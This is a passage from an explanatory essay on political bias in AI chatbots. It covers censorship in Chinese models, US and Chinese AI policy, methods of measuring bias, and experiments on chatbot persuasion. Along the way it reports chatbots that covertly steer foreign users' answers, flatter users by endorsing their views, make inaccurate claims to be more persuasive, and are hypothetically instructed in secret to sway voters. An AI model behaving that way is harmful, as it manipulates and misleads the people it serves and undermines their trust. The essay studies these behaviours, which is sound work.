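This was one pair of models, and other researchers have found that DeepSeek's restrictions did pass to smaller models trained on its outputs. The training material could explain the difference. CTGT wanted its model to learn calculations such as option pricing, and worked examples of these are unlikely to teach a model a position on Xinjiang. If this explanation is right, a company that distils a Chinese model for a narrow purpose may well avoid copying its politics, while one that trains on its general conversation would be more likely to copy them.

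Ozerov found that Chinese models typically refused less and leaned less towards Beijing when he ran them inside software for coding agents, without retraining them. So although the restrictions survive a download, they are not fixed. Most of the influence these restrictions have abroad comes from developers who have no reason to look for them.

### What Washington says it wants

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, on the same day as the order against "woke AI". The plan calls for AI systems "built from the ground up with freedom of speech and expression in mind". It also says the United States should have leading open models "founded on American values", partly because such models could become global standards. These passages treat free expression as an American value that other countries would be better off sharing.

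The plan directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on AI risks, so the plan's version of American values is closer to one party's than the phrase suggests. The plan doesn't explain how an American model should answer questions on which Americans disagree.

Trump signed a separate order that day to promote exports. It lets companies propose packages that combine chips, models, applications and security, and the government can help finance the ones it selects. The order's stated aim is that American "technologies, standards, and governance models are adopted worldwide", which would "secure our continued technological dominance" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government*). Two countries can't both be dominant, so only one can achieve that aim. But the order deals more with selling technology than with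 what chatbots should tell users abroad.

Lutnick said the DeepSeek evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". From Jakarta, of course, American AI is foreign too.

OpenAI describes the same contest as one between democratic and authoritarian AI. In May 2025 it launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers governments help with data centres and a ChatGPT adapted to local languages and culture. The company uses "democratic AI" to mean, among other things, that people can choose how they use and direct AI and that governments can't use it to amass control. The programme's first partner was the United Arab Emirates, which is not a democracy. A company that wants to sell data centres has commercial reasons both to describe its product as the democratic choice and to be lenient about who buys it.

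### What Beijing proposes

China's formal proposals emphasize each state's right to govern AI at home. Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023 at a forum of the Belt and Road, China's worldwide infrastructure programme. The initiative asks anyone supplying AI to other countries to respect those countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's affairs. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China published an action plan that promised developing countries help with AI infrastructure and skills.

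Taken at face value, this is an offer to share control. Each government would set the rules for chatbots in its own country, and none would use chatbots to influence another country's citizens. Governments in Africa and Southeast Asia have practical reasons to like the offer, since China provides them with cheap models they can modify. But control would be shared only among governments, so a citizen who wants a chatbot to discuss their own government's human rights abuses would gain nothing. Colville and colleagues warn that the principle of non-interference also shields states from outside criticism of such abuses.

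China's leaders also want AI to increase the country's influence abroad. In 2018 Xi said AI could have a "lead goose effect", in which the country in front sets the direction for those behind. The same year, Gao Wen, a scientist who had briefed the leadership on AI, wrote that pioneers in the field would "command greater discourse power on the international stage". Colville and colleagues also cite officials and scholars who hope AI will carry positive stories about China past the Western "information cocoon".

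That ambition is hard to reconcile with the promise not to manipulate foreign opinion. The models' behaviour doesn't show which aim matters more, because the domestic test would produce much of the same slant even if officials in Beijing didn't care what foreigners read. Some evidence suggests an effort aimed at foreigners. The China Media Project found that certain Qwen models gave guided answers in English that they didn't give in Chinese. It also got Qwen3 to describe instructions to keep answers about China's reputation positive, according to Axios' *Chinese AI models push pro-China views* (2026). The second finding is weak evidence, since models often give made-up explanations of their own behaviour.

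### India, Turkey and national models

In February 2024 an Indian user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had called his policies fascist, but it gave a more guarded answer to the same question about Donald Trump. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, India's deputy minister for information technology, said the answer about Modi broke Indian law. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem and admitted that Gemini could be unreliable on political topics.

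On 1 March the ministry advised large platforms to get government permission before offering undertested AI models in India. After start-ups complained, it withdrew that requirement two weeks later and asked for labels instead. Meanwhile, after India objected to one of Gemini's answers about its leader, Google stopped Gemini from answering many questions about elections as a precaution, first in India and then in other countries.

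In July 2025, the same week it praised Hitler, Grok insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and Turkey's founder, Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, in replies to Turkish users. Insulting either man is a crime in Turkey. Prosecutors in Ankara opened an investigation, and a court ordered internet providers to block some of Grok's posts. People outside Turkey could still read them.

Both governments applied their existing limits on speech to chatbots. Neither asked for a chatbot that would praise its leader to foreigners. A legal block on certain posts is also a much narrower measure than China's system, which tests a model before the public can use it.

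Other states have tried to supply their own models, partly because of language. Singapore's digital minister has said that Western models trained mainly on English may not meet the needs of Singapore and its neighbours. The country's national AI programme develops SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asian languages. Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain launched an Arabic chatbot in August 2025 and promotes it as rooted in Islamic culture and values.

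Few countries can afford to train a large model from scratch, so developers of national models often adapt a foreign one. Singapore built a 2025 version of SEA-LION on the Chinese model Qwen. NurAI, a Malaysian chatbot marketed as consistent with Islamic law, is one of the China Media Project's case studies of how developers reuse Chinese models. Developers could remove Chinese restrictions and add local knowledge, but they could also add local restrictions. Colville and colleagues report that adaptations in India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates censored human rights content or promoted narrower definitions of rights.

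### A say at home or influence abroad

Governments aren't competing when each seeks a say over chatbots at home, because they can all have one at the same time. India can restrict answers about Modi without making it any harder for Turkey to restrict answers about Erdoğan, though the citizens of both countries may be worse off.

Competition for influence over third countries, by contrast, is partly zero-sum. If developers in those countries build 100 popular chatbots, 50 on American models and 50 on Chinese ones, China can gain ten only if the United States loses ten. But if developers retrain 40 of the 100 to suit local users, both countries will have little influence over those 40.

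The US government doesn't seem to be single-mindedly trying to win that contest. Rai mentions that it briefly banned overseas access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, which it would be unlikely to do if its main goal were to put American values into foreign chatbots. CAISI also let its political testing lapse, or at least stopped publishing it, while continuing to test for cyberattacks. Federal buyers can ask whether foreign rules shaped a model, but that protects only the government's own purchases.

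Some Americans want to exclude China altogether. An article from CNAS (2026), a Washington security think tank, urges the government to "go on offense" and "degrade China's AI developers". Its reasons are ideological alignment, security flaws and lost business, so a government that took this advice might be acting mainly on the last two.

China comes closer to meeting the test of reach, since its leaders have said for years that they want to influence what foreigners read. But its companies spread their models by publishing the parameters, which lets anyone abroad remove their political slant. A government determined to control foreign users' answers permanently would prefer a service that runs on Chinese servers, though cheap, open models are better at winning customers.

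Beijing also keeps rules that drive some of those customers away. Many governments and users distrust Chinese models because of censorship, according to an East Asia Forum article summarized in IANS's *Chinese AI models lack credible data due to censorship* (2026). CTGT's chief executive told Albergotti that American financial firms were "stuck in paralysis" over whether to use them. If influence abroad were Beijing's main aim, it would have good reason to push companies to publish the less restricted versions its rules allow for foreigners.

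## Tests of political slant, and experiments on whether chatbots change minds

Many American complaints about chatbots began with a few screenshots. A screenshot can show that a chatbot once gave a lopsided answer, but not that it leans that way in general or that the lean changes anybody's mind. Researchers and AI companies have been testing both questions since 2023. Their measurements of slant depend heavily on the method. Most of their persuasion experiments use chatbots told to persuade, which ordinary users seldom encounter.

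### Questionnaires and opinion polls

The quickest way to test a chatbot for political slant is to give it a political questionnaire written for people. The best known, the Political Compass, asks whether the respondent agrees with 62 statements about the economy and society. The answers place the respondent on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian.

In early tests, chatbots leaned left. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) gave ChatGPT 630 statements from the Political Compass and from two websites that help German and Dutch voters choose a party. ChatGPT's answers favoured taxes on flights, limits on rent increases and legal abortion, and the researchers called its outlook pro-environmental and left-libertarian. The following year, David Rozado gave 11 questionnaires to 24 conversational models. On most of the questionnaires, most of the models scored left of centre.

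*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared several models' answers to 1,498 questions from American surveys with the answers of 60 groups in the population. For example, if 70% of Democrats and 30% of Republicans support a policy, a model that chooses "support" 65% of the time answers more like a Democrat. The models differed from the public about as much as Democrats and Republicans differ on climate change, and some models trained on human feedback leaned left. But polls measure what is popular, which may be unfair or false, so a model that matched the public perfectly would repeat the public's mistakes.

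Companies have since replaced the models in these studies. The researchers also made the models choose from a fixed list of answers, which users rarely do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger and colleagues, 2024) found that models answered differently when they could reply freely, and that their choices changed with the wording of the instruction to choose. A model may not choose at all unless someone makes it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024), a neutral version of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 declined to take a stance on 76% of the Political Compass statements.

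A score near the centre can also mislead, because a model that picks answers at random will agree with about as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones and so appear moderate. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of how stable Political Compass scores are, suggests that weak understanding of the statements often explains the near-centre scores of the smallest models.

### Scoring a pair of requests

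People are more likely to ask a chatbot to explain or write something than to pick an option from a list. Testers can imitate these open-ended requests with prompt pairs, the method the White House budget office suggests to federal buyers. In November 2025 Anthropic automated this method and ran it on six models, using 1,350 prompt pairs on 150 topics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains the scoring.

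Suppose a tester asks a model for an essay arguing that the United States should admit more immigrants, and then for one arguing that it should admit fewer. The first essay has three detailed paragraphs with economic figures. The second has four bullet points and a warning that many economists disagree. A grader, in this case Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks three things:

1. Even-handedness. The essays differ in depth and in the strength of their evidence, so the pair fails.
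2. Opposing perspectives. Only the second essay mentions the other side's view, so one answer out of two counts.
3. Refusals. The model wrote both essays, so it has none.

The pair would also fail if the essay for more immigration had been the short one. The overall score therefore measures how often a model treats the two sides differently, not which side it favours.

| Model | Even-handedness | Approximate number of failed pairs | Tested with a system prompt? |
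|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 40 | No |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 55 | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 70 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 80 | Yes |
| GPT-5 | 89% | 150 | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 460 | Yes |

Anthropic treated the top four as roughly equal. Claude had a system prompt that asks for political balance, while GPT-5 had no system prompt, so the set-up may explain part of the gap between them.

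Grok's high score on Anthropic's test does not necessarily contradict the rightward shift that the New York Times found, because xAI often changed Grok's instructions and the two tests measured different things. A chatbot can write equally good essays for both sides and still favour one side when a user asks which party's policies work better. Only one of the nine types of request in Anthropic's test asked for the model's opinion.

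The measure of opposing perspectives is harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged the other side in 46% of its answers and Grok 4 in 34%. Users may want opposing views when they are trying to understand an issue, but not when they have asked for a persuasive essay.

### OpenAI's five versions of a question

A month earlier, OpenAI had published its own test in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). The test has about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question. On immigration, the most liberal version includes a complaint about "racist border militarization", and the most conservative includes the claim that the country "is being invaded". The other three are calmer, and one of them is neutral.

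A GPT-5 model gives each answer a score from 0 to 1, where a lower score means less bias. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's viewpoint
- presenting a political opinion as the model's own
- covering only one side of a question that has several
- refusing to discuss politics without a good reason

The older models GPT-4o and o3 scored up to 0.107 and 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. All of them did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on angry ones. Angry liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angry conservative ones did. So an angry liberal may get more agreement from ChatGPT than an angry conservative would, and a tester using only calm requests would miss this.

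OpenAI also applied the test to a sample of real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers showed any political bias. The figure is so low partly because most people ask ChatGPT about other things. If 2% of its answers concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean 0.5% of the political answers were biased.

Edwards (2025) objected in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI never really defines bias. The five faults are a loose definition, but they mostly concern how ChatGPT talks to its users. A calm answer that consistently relied on one side's experts might avoid most of them.

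### Companies and models as graders

Both companies chose the questions, decided what counted as fair and used their own models as graders. They had political and commercial reasons to want good results. A company can also train a model to do well on its own test, which helps users only if the test measures the right thing.

There are some reasons to trust Anthropic's figures anyway. The company reported slightly higher scores for two competitors than for its own models. It also published the questions and the grading instructions, so a rival could rerun the test and show publicly if the figures were wrong.

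Models can grade thousands of answers affordably and consistently. When Anthropic had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade the same pairs of answers for even-handedness, they agreed 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. The two models disagreed most notably about Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

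But graders can agree and still be wrong, because models trained on similar text might all mistake one side's vocabulary for neutral language. *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning, and that they correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2% of far-right content. Comparing two essays is easier than placing an article on a political spectrum, so this doesn't invalidate the companies' scores, but it is a good reason to have people check a sample of them.

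### What ordinary users notice

Another approach is to let the public judge. In 2025 Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford collected answers to 30 political questions from 24 models. They removed the models' names and had 10,007 Americans compare the answers in pairs. Each person made about 18 judgments on average.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) found that Democrats and Republicans both thought nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They saw Google's Gemini models as the most neutral and OpenAI's as the most slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business reported that people thought nearly all the models' answers leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. A simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem more balanced, especially to Republicans.

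This method avoids the problem of biased graders, but it measures impressions, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party. The researchers doubt that this explains much of their result, because most of their questions involved conflicts between values that facts can't settle. Democrats also noticed a lean towards their own side, which supports the result.

The public's low opinion of OpenAI's models is compatible with OpenAI's later results. The raters judged models from before GPT-5, and many raters may have noticed a one-sided choice of arguments that OpenAI's grader would have scored as a minor fault.

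### Independent tests in 2026

More recently, Sakhawat and colleagues scored models on several dimensions rather than a single left-right scale, and found that closed models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than open-weight ones. A company could therefore bring its model's average score close to the centre while the model still leaned to one side on the subjects that cause the most anger.

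*Poli-Bias* (2026) applied the paired method to international conflicts. It gave models the same legal scenario twice with different countries, and ran control comparisons to allow for ordinary variation between answers. Several models judged equivalent conduct differently depending on the country, and the two Chinese models from the Qwen3.5 family did so most. Excluding pairs in which a model refused or rejected the scenario greatly reduced the Qwen models' bias scores, so much of their apparent bias came from refusing to discuss one country's conduct while discussing another's.

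*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) summarizes the research on political bias as showing that most larger models lean slightly left on average. That seems fair, although how slight the lean is depends on the test. It means American conservatives had a real pattern to complain about, whatever their motives.

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall argues that without better ways to measure ideological bias, technology executives will in effect decide their models' political positions. A government that wants neutral chatbots also has this measurement problem, because it must first choose a test, and a model can pass one test and fail another.

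### Chatbots with instructions to persuade

A chatbot's political lean gives rivals a reason to worry only if it affects what people think or do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of whether chatbots can change political opinions. The researchers had 76,977 British adults each talk with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and told each model which position to argue for. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after the chat, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

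A chat of about nine minutes moved opinion by 9.4 points on average. The researchers estimated that combining the most effective models and methods would move it by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. In two comparisons, conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, despite widespread fears about personalized propaganda.

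Post-training made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their post-training were 3.5 points apart, while ten times as much computing power in training added about 1.6 points. The researchers also improved a small open-weight Llama model by having it draft at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one that another model predicted would be most persuasive. That raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, at least matching an older version of GPT-4o. A campaign with modest resources can therefore build a persuasive chatbot, but it would still have to get voters to talk to it.

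In a companion study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential race. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the shift in participants' views at around 2 to 3 points out of 100, which is more than a typical political advertisement achieves. In Canada and Poland, the shift reached 10 points among people who had supported the other side. About one in ten participants there changed how they would vote if the election were held that day, according to *Studies* (2025), an AFP report in The Star.

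The American effect may have been smaller because most voters already had firm opinions about Trump. In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested a less familiar question, a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, and found a shift of more than 10 points. Nature Asia noted that participants in these experiments knew the AI would try to persuade them, which makes it harder to predict what would happen when people ask a chatbot about an election.

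*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people in two experiments and compared chatbots directly with a campaign advertisement. One issue was whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. A chat raised support for this by about 20 percentage points, and a campaign video raised it by 13.5. The median chat included more than 600 words from the chatbot, while the video lasted a minute at most. A campaign can also show a video to millions of people who would never agree to a political chat.

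Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. In the second experiment, where each chatbot argued against the participant's own view, Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the share of people on its side by about 19 points and Grok 4 by 12. Every model was more persuasive when it argued for the more Democratic position. This may reflect a difference between the models' liberal and conservative arguments, but the two sides' arguments were also shown to different people, and the experiment covered only two issues.

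### How long the effects last

These large effects fade only partly within a month. In the 2025 British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained at that point, and Lin and colleagues found that about a third remained.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. It compared AI models with ordinary people, professional fundraisers and elite debaters, including four world champions, in nearly 19,000 conversations. The models moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 8.3 for the debaters, or 9.7 after coaching that let them study the AI's tactics. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4.

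So one conversation still has a small effect after most of a year. If the effects of repeated conversations add up, this favours the owner of a popular chatbot, who can reach the same people many times. But no one has shown that the effects do add up, and people may stop changing their minds after the first few conversations.

Some experiments also measured actions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The models that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most action, so a shift in opinion on a 100-point scale is a poor guide to how many people will vote differently.

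### Persuasion and accuracy

In the *Science* study, 81% of the models' factual claims were accurate, but the methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. Telling models to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies, and it cut the newer GPT-4o's share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

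Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, and a model that makes a lot of claims quickly will get more of them wrong. The false claims themselves don't seem to have changed people's minds. When the researchers told a Llama model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The 2026 contest with human experts also supports the link between the number of claims and persuasion. Limiting the AI to messages of human length and speed cut its claims per conversation from about 37 to 12, and it then did no better than the coached debaters.

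Experiments by Chen and colleagues complicate this explanation. The same instruction to provide information made Claude more persuasive but GPT-5 much less persuasive, and conversations with more sources and numbers didn't change opinions more. The effect of including many facts in a conversation may depend on the model.

In the 2026 study, people who heard more false claims were hardly more likely to suspect that their partner had lied, so users are not much of a safeguard. Lin and colleagues also found that models supporting right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. Vargiu and Nai think the models may contain more information that supports the left. If so, a conservative party's chatbot could argue the party's case without refusing and still get more facts wrong than a left-wing party's chatbot.

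### Chatbots that only lean

The researchers in these experiments told the models to change people's minds, so the results don't show how a chatbot's default slant affects users. A chatbot that leans left by default might do no more than put one side's arguments first, choose a friendlier word or leave out an objection. The public fights have mostly been about this kind of slant, but much less research covers it.

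Fisher and colleagues had 299 Democrats and Republicans use a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral, without telling them it might be biased. In one task, participants learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to end. Most of them used the chatbot like a search engine, and in 81% of their opening questions they just asked what the topic was. In another task, they divided a city's remaining money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare, and asked the chatbot for feedback.

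People usually moved towards the chatbot's side, even when it opposed their own party. Democrats who consulted the conservative version cut the share for education by 5.7 percentage points and raised the share for veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5. Participants who noticed the bias were no less affected by it.

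This shows that a slanted source can influence people who only came for information. But the researchers reinforced the slant with explicit instructions on each topic, so it was probably much stronger than an ordinary chatbot's. They also measured opinions right after the chat, on subjects that few people had thought about.

In *Hidden Persuaders*, Yujin Potter and colleagues (2024) had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4 over five exchanges. The researchers didn't tell the models to favour either candidate, but Joe Biden's lead among the participants grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. Hackenburg and colleagues cite this study as evidence that everyday chats can shift political views. It is the most direct evidence on the effects of models' default behaviour, though the models are old, and many people never discuss candidates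 with a chatbot unless a researcher asks them to.

Chatbots tend to agree with users, which makes them less able to move everyone toward the same views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* cites research in which chatbots endorsed users' opinions and beliefs almost 50% more than human judges did. A chatbot that flatters everybody would push liberals and conservatives further apart, and neither party would gain much from owning it.

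### What control of a popular default could be worth

Small effects can matter when many people use the same chatbot. Suppose ten million people vote in an election, and two million of them ask one popular chatbot about the candidates. If its political slant changes the vote of one user in 200, then 10,000 votes move from one candidate to the other, which changes the margin by 20,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total. That would decide only a very close race. If the company secretly told the chatbot to persuade users and it won over one in 40, the margin would change by one percentage point.

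These rates are invented, and the second is well below the one in ten who switched in Canada and Poland, but they would still give a party a reason to care about chatbots that its own supporters never use. In the earlier example of two groups with a chatbot each, *w* would be above zero. The experiments don't show that it is above 1, the point at which a fight with even odds becomes better than separate chatbots.

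A party that wants votes should care most about the chatbots that undecided voters and opponents use. The *Science* study found much larger shifts among people who disagreed at the start, and a chatbot used only by conservatives would rarely reach such people if it argued for conservative views. Influence over ChatGPT's default would do more to help either party win elections than a chatbot of its own.

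Companies may have more of this power than parties do. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every campaign could use the best models, developers could still give one side an advantage by choosing which positions their models will argue for. For example, a company could have its chatbot refuse to write campaign messages for one side of a referendum, even if the chatbot's ordinary answers showed no slant.

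Trump's order on "woke AI" and the first complaints about ChatGPT both came before the *Science* and *Nature* papers, so the experiments can't explain why the political fights began. Politicians may have assumed that chatbots persuade people, as they have long assumed about television, but they didn't have this evidence.

Accusing a chatbot of bias can also reduce its influence. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to correct an economic misconception each of them held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning made the correction 28% less effective, and the share of firm believers who completely reversed their view fell from 34% to 22%. People who saw this warning also wrote and argued more. Politicians who call a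 chatbot biased may therefore reduce its influence on their own supporters even if the company changes none of its answers, though most of the chatbot's influence remained in this experiment.

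## Whether the contest could be settled by sharing, and how long a victory lasts

In the example of two evenly matched groups with a chatbot each, both do better by sharing unless they care more about the other side's chatbot than about their own. Researchers, companies and governments have proposed several ways to share control of chatbots' values. Most already exist in some form, but the fights have continued.

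### Neutral defaults

Nearly everyone in the American disputes claims to want a default that favours nobody, but the two sides disagree about what counts as neutral. Trump's order requires the models that agencies buy to be neutral. Google says it built Gemini to avoid favouring any ideology, and Anthropic says it trains Claude to treat political viewpoints equally, according to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT and Gemini could be quietly affecting your voting decisions, analysis shows*. But Trump's order made Democrats fear that chatbots would tilt to the right, as Schaul reported in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026).

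Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that complete neutrality is impossible. A moderate answer is also a political position, and a chatbot that stays silent helps whichever side is already stronger. Nobody can fully know a developer's intentions or foresee all the effects of an answer, so nobody could confirm that a model was neutral. Models' answers also vary by chance, so a model that is balanced on average will sometimes give a slanted reply.

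Although these arguments rule out perfect neutrality, the researchers follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they compare ways to get closer to it. A chatbot can refuse all political questions, which treats the two sides alike but may keep people from learning their rights. It can instead answer with a related fact. If asked how much of a budget should go to schools, it might say that the current share is 30%, though some users would take that as an endorsement. Or it can give everyone the same answer, so that people in liberal and conservative states get equally good help with registering to vote.

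Fisher and colleagues also tested several models. GPT-4o presented more than one view in 99.3% of its answers to questions of political opinion, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side in about 21%. These figures are uncertain because GPT-4o labelled the answers, and human checkers agreed on only 75% of a small sample. The researchers thought a model should plainly support the rights in the United Nations' declaration, but when asked about them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69% of the time and avoided the question 17% of the time. A government that rejects some of those rights might call Claude's answers neutral.

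The problem persists in newer models. In the Washington Post's June 2026 test, Claude Opus 4.8 presented both sides in 57% of its answers and only left-leaning arguments in the other 43%, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

### Several views, or the user's own

A chatbot could also set out every reasonable view and let the user choose. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) calls this Overton pluralism, after the "Overton window", the range of opinions the public finds acceptable. If a question has an answer that anyone can verify or almost everybody accepts, the chatbot should give it. Otherwise it should present all the answers that have some evidence behind them or that a significant share of people would support.

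One way to find those answers is to survey people, group similar replies, and keep the groups that meet a minimum size. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people about immigration, and 400 want less, 330 want the same amount, 210 want more, 40 want to end it altogether, and 20 want to open the borders completely. The chatbot would present three views if the minimum were 5% and all five if it were 2%, so whoever sets the minimum decides whether ending all immigration counts as a reasonable view.

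Building a model that presents several views in one answer has become easier. An earlier method combined a main model with several others that represented particular communities, and needed a further model to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to do all of this. The answers can still be long, and giving each view equal space can make a weak position look as strong as a good one. A chatbot could state how much support each view has, but Sorensen and colleagues note that models are bad at this.

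American companies such as OpenAI and Meta have largely accepted this settlement. The Chinese government could hardly accept it on the question of Taiwan, because a chatbot that presented independence as a reasonable view would risk breaking China's ban on undermining national unity.

A model could instead match the spread of opinion in a population. That suits researchers who want to simulate a survey, but it would be an odd way to answer voters. If 60% of the public supported a policy, the chatbot would tell 60 of every 100 users that it supported the policy and the other 40 that it opposed it, so each user would still hear only one side.

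The chatbot could also adopt each user's outlook, an option OpenAI proposed giving users in 2023. A developer can do this by storing a prompt for each user or by retraining a small fraction of the model's parameters. One of the researchers behind an MIT study of 16 million election answers told Fortune (2025) that it might be better to start with a fairly generic answer and adapt it over the conversation.

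Current chatbots don't simply mirror their users' politics. In a Financial Times analysis, John Burn-Murdoch had chatbots discuss 61 political topics with simulated users, half of whom were given personas based on real Americans' beliefs. Hvylya's *Grok Nudges Right, GPT Nudges Left* reports that on average the chatbots moved committed partisans on both sides away from the extremes, even when they knew the user's politics. Most other simulated users drifted slightly to the left. If real people respond similarly, moderates might welcome the pull away from the extremes, but conservatives would have reason to object to the leftward drift.

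### Public input

If no answer is neutral, the public could at least help write the rules. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the results. But Anthropic still writes Claude's constitution itself, and OpenAI writes its own guidelines.

Whether a principle is adopted can depend on the voting rule. Suppose that 550 of 1,000 participants are liberal and 450 are conservative, and that 90% of the liberals and 10% of the conservatives support a principle. It gets 540 votes and passes by simple majority. If it also needs a majority within each camp, it fails because only 45 conservatives support it. The second rule protects the smaller camp, but the only principles that pass may be too vague to settle an argument about immigration.

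MacAskill and Davidson (2026), in *The importance of AI character*, propose a different bargain, "compromise alignment". Developers would find out what a broad coalition of powerful people could accept, get their agreement in advance, and let outsiders verify that the models comply. This might prevent a government from seizing an AI company whose model it feared. It would give ordinary users much less say than a public vote would, and no government in these disputes has agreed to anything like it.

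### Disclosure of a viewpoint

More sides support disclosure than any other settlement. Trump's order and the FTC's proposal both include some form of it, and the digital rights groups that oppose the FTC also accept some form. The America First Policy Institute wants companies to disclose which values their systems prioritize, according to Political Bytes' *The AI You Use Everyday Is Biased* (2026).

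Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would show a model's lean separately on economic questions, social questions and attitudes to the establishment. The label would also describe the training data and the people who developed and tested the model, and it would differ by country. They leave open who should decide what goes on it, and the parties would probably start fighting again over that decision. If a company labelled a model that favours legal abortion "liberal", some people would be offended, and others would be offended if the label said "mainstream".

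Labels may not reduce a slanted chatbot's influence either, since people in the GPT-3.5 experiment who noticed the bias were no less affected by it. So labels may satisfy someone who objects to deception, but not someone who fears the chatbot's effect on other voters.

### Separate chatbots for separate camps

If each camp had its own chatbot, bias in any one of them would matter less, just as bias in one newspaper matters less when readers can choose others with different politics. Gab, a right-wing social network, offers a chatbot called Arya, and Trump's network Truth Social has one called Truth Search. Brookings tested both chatbots with the Political Compass and a 16-question Pew Research Center quiz.

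Arya was the most conservative of the seven chatbots tested. It rated Republicans 70 out of 100 and Democrats 20, while nearly all the others gave both parties 50 or declined to rate them. But when the researchers repeated the 80 or so questions, Arya gave a different answer to 42.5% of them. It also gave jumbled replies such as "agreeStrongly". Truth Search cited mostly conservative outlets but still scored left of centre on both quizzes. Its answers come from Perplexity's search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed little besides the sources.

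Arya did worse by its makers' standards in the Washington Post's test. The Decoder reported that it gave left-leaning arguments twelve times as often as right-leaning ones. Gab may have changed the model between the two tests. It is also easier to train a model to pick conservative options in a quiz than to argue like a conservative in its own words. Grok gave more right-leaning answers than any other model the Post tested, but it too leaned left more often than right.

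Liu and colleagues trained small models to side almost entirely with one party or the other, so a consistently conservative chatbot should be possible. Until someone builds a good one, conservatives who reject separate chatbots may just be rejecting bad products. So their continued complaints about ChatGPT are weaker evidence than they seem that they refuse to share.

A chatbot made for one political camp can also reach people outside it. Gab put its AI on X, where many people wouldn't know who had made it, according to FCAS, a group that campaigns against antisemitism. FCAS also reported in 2025 that 5.8 million accounts had tagged Grok in more than 44 million posts since March of that year.

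### What users would still have in common

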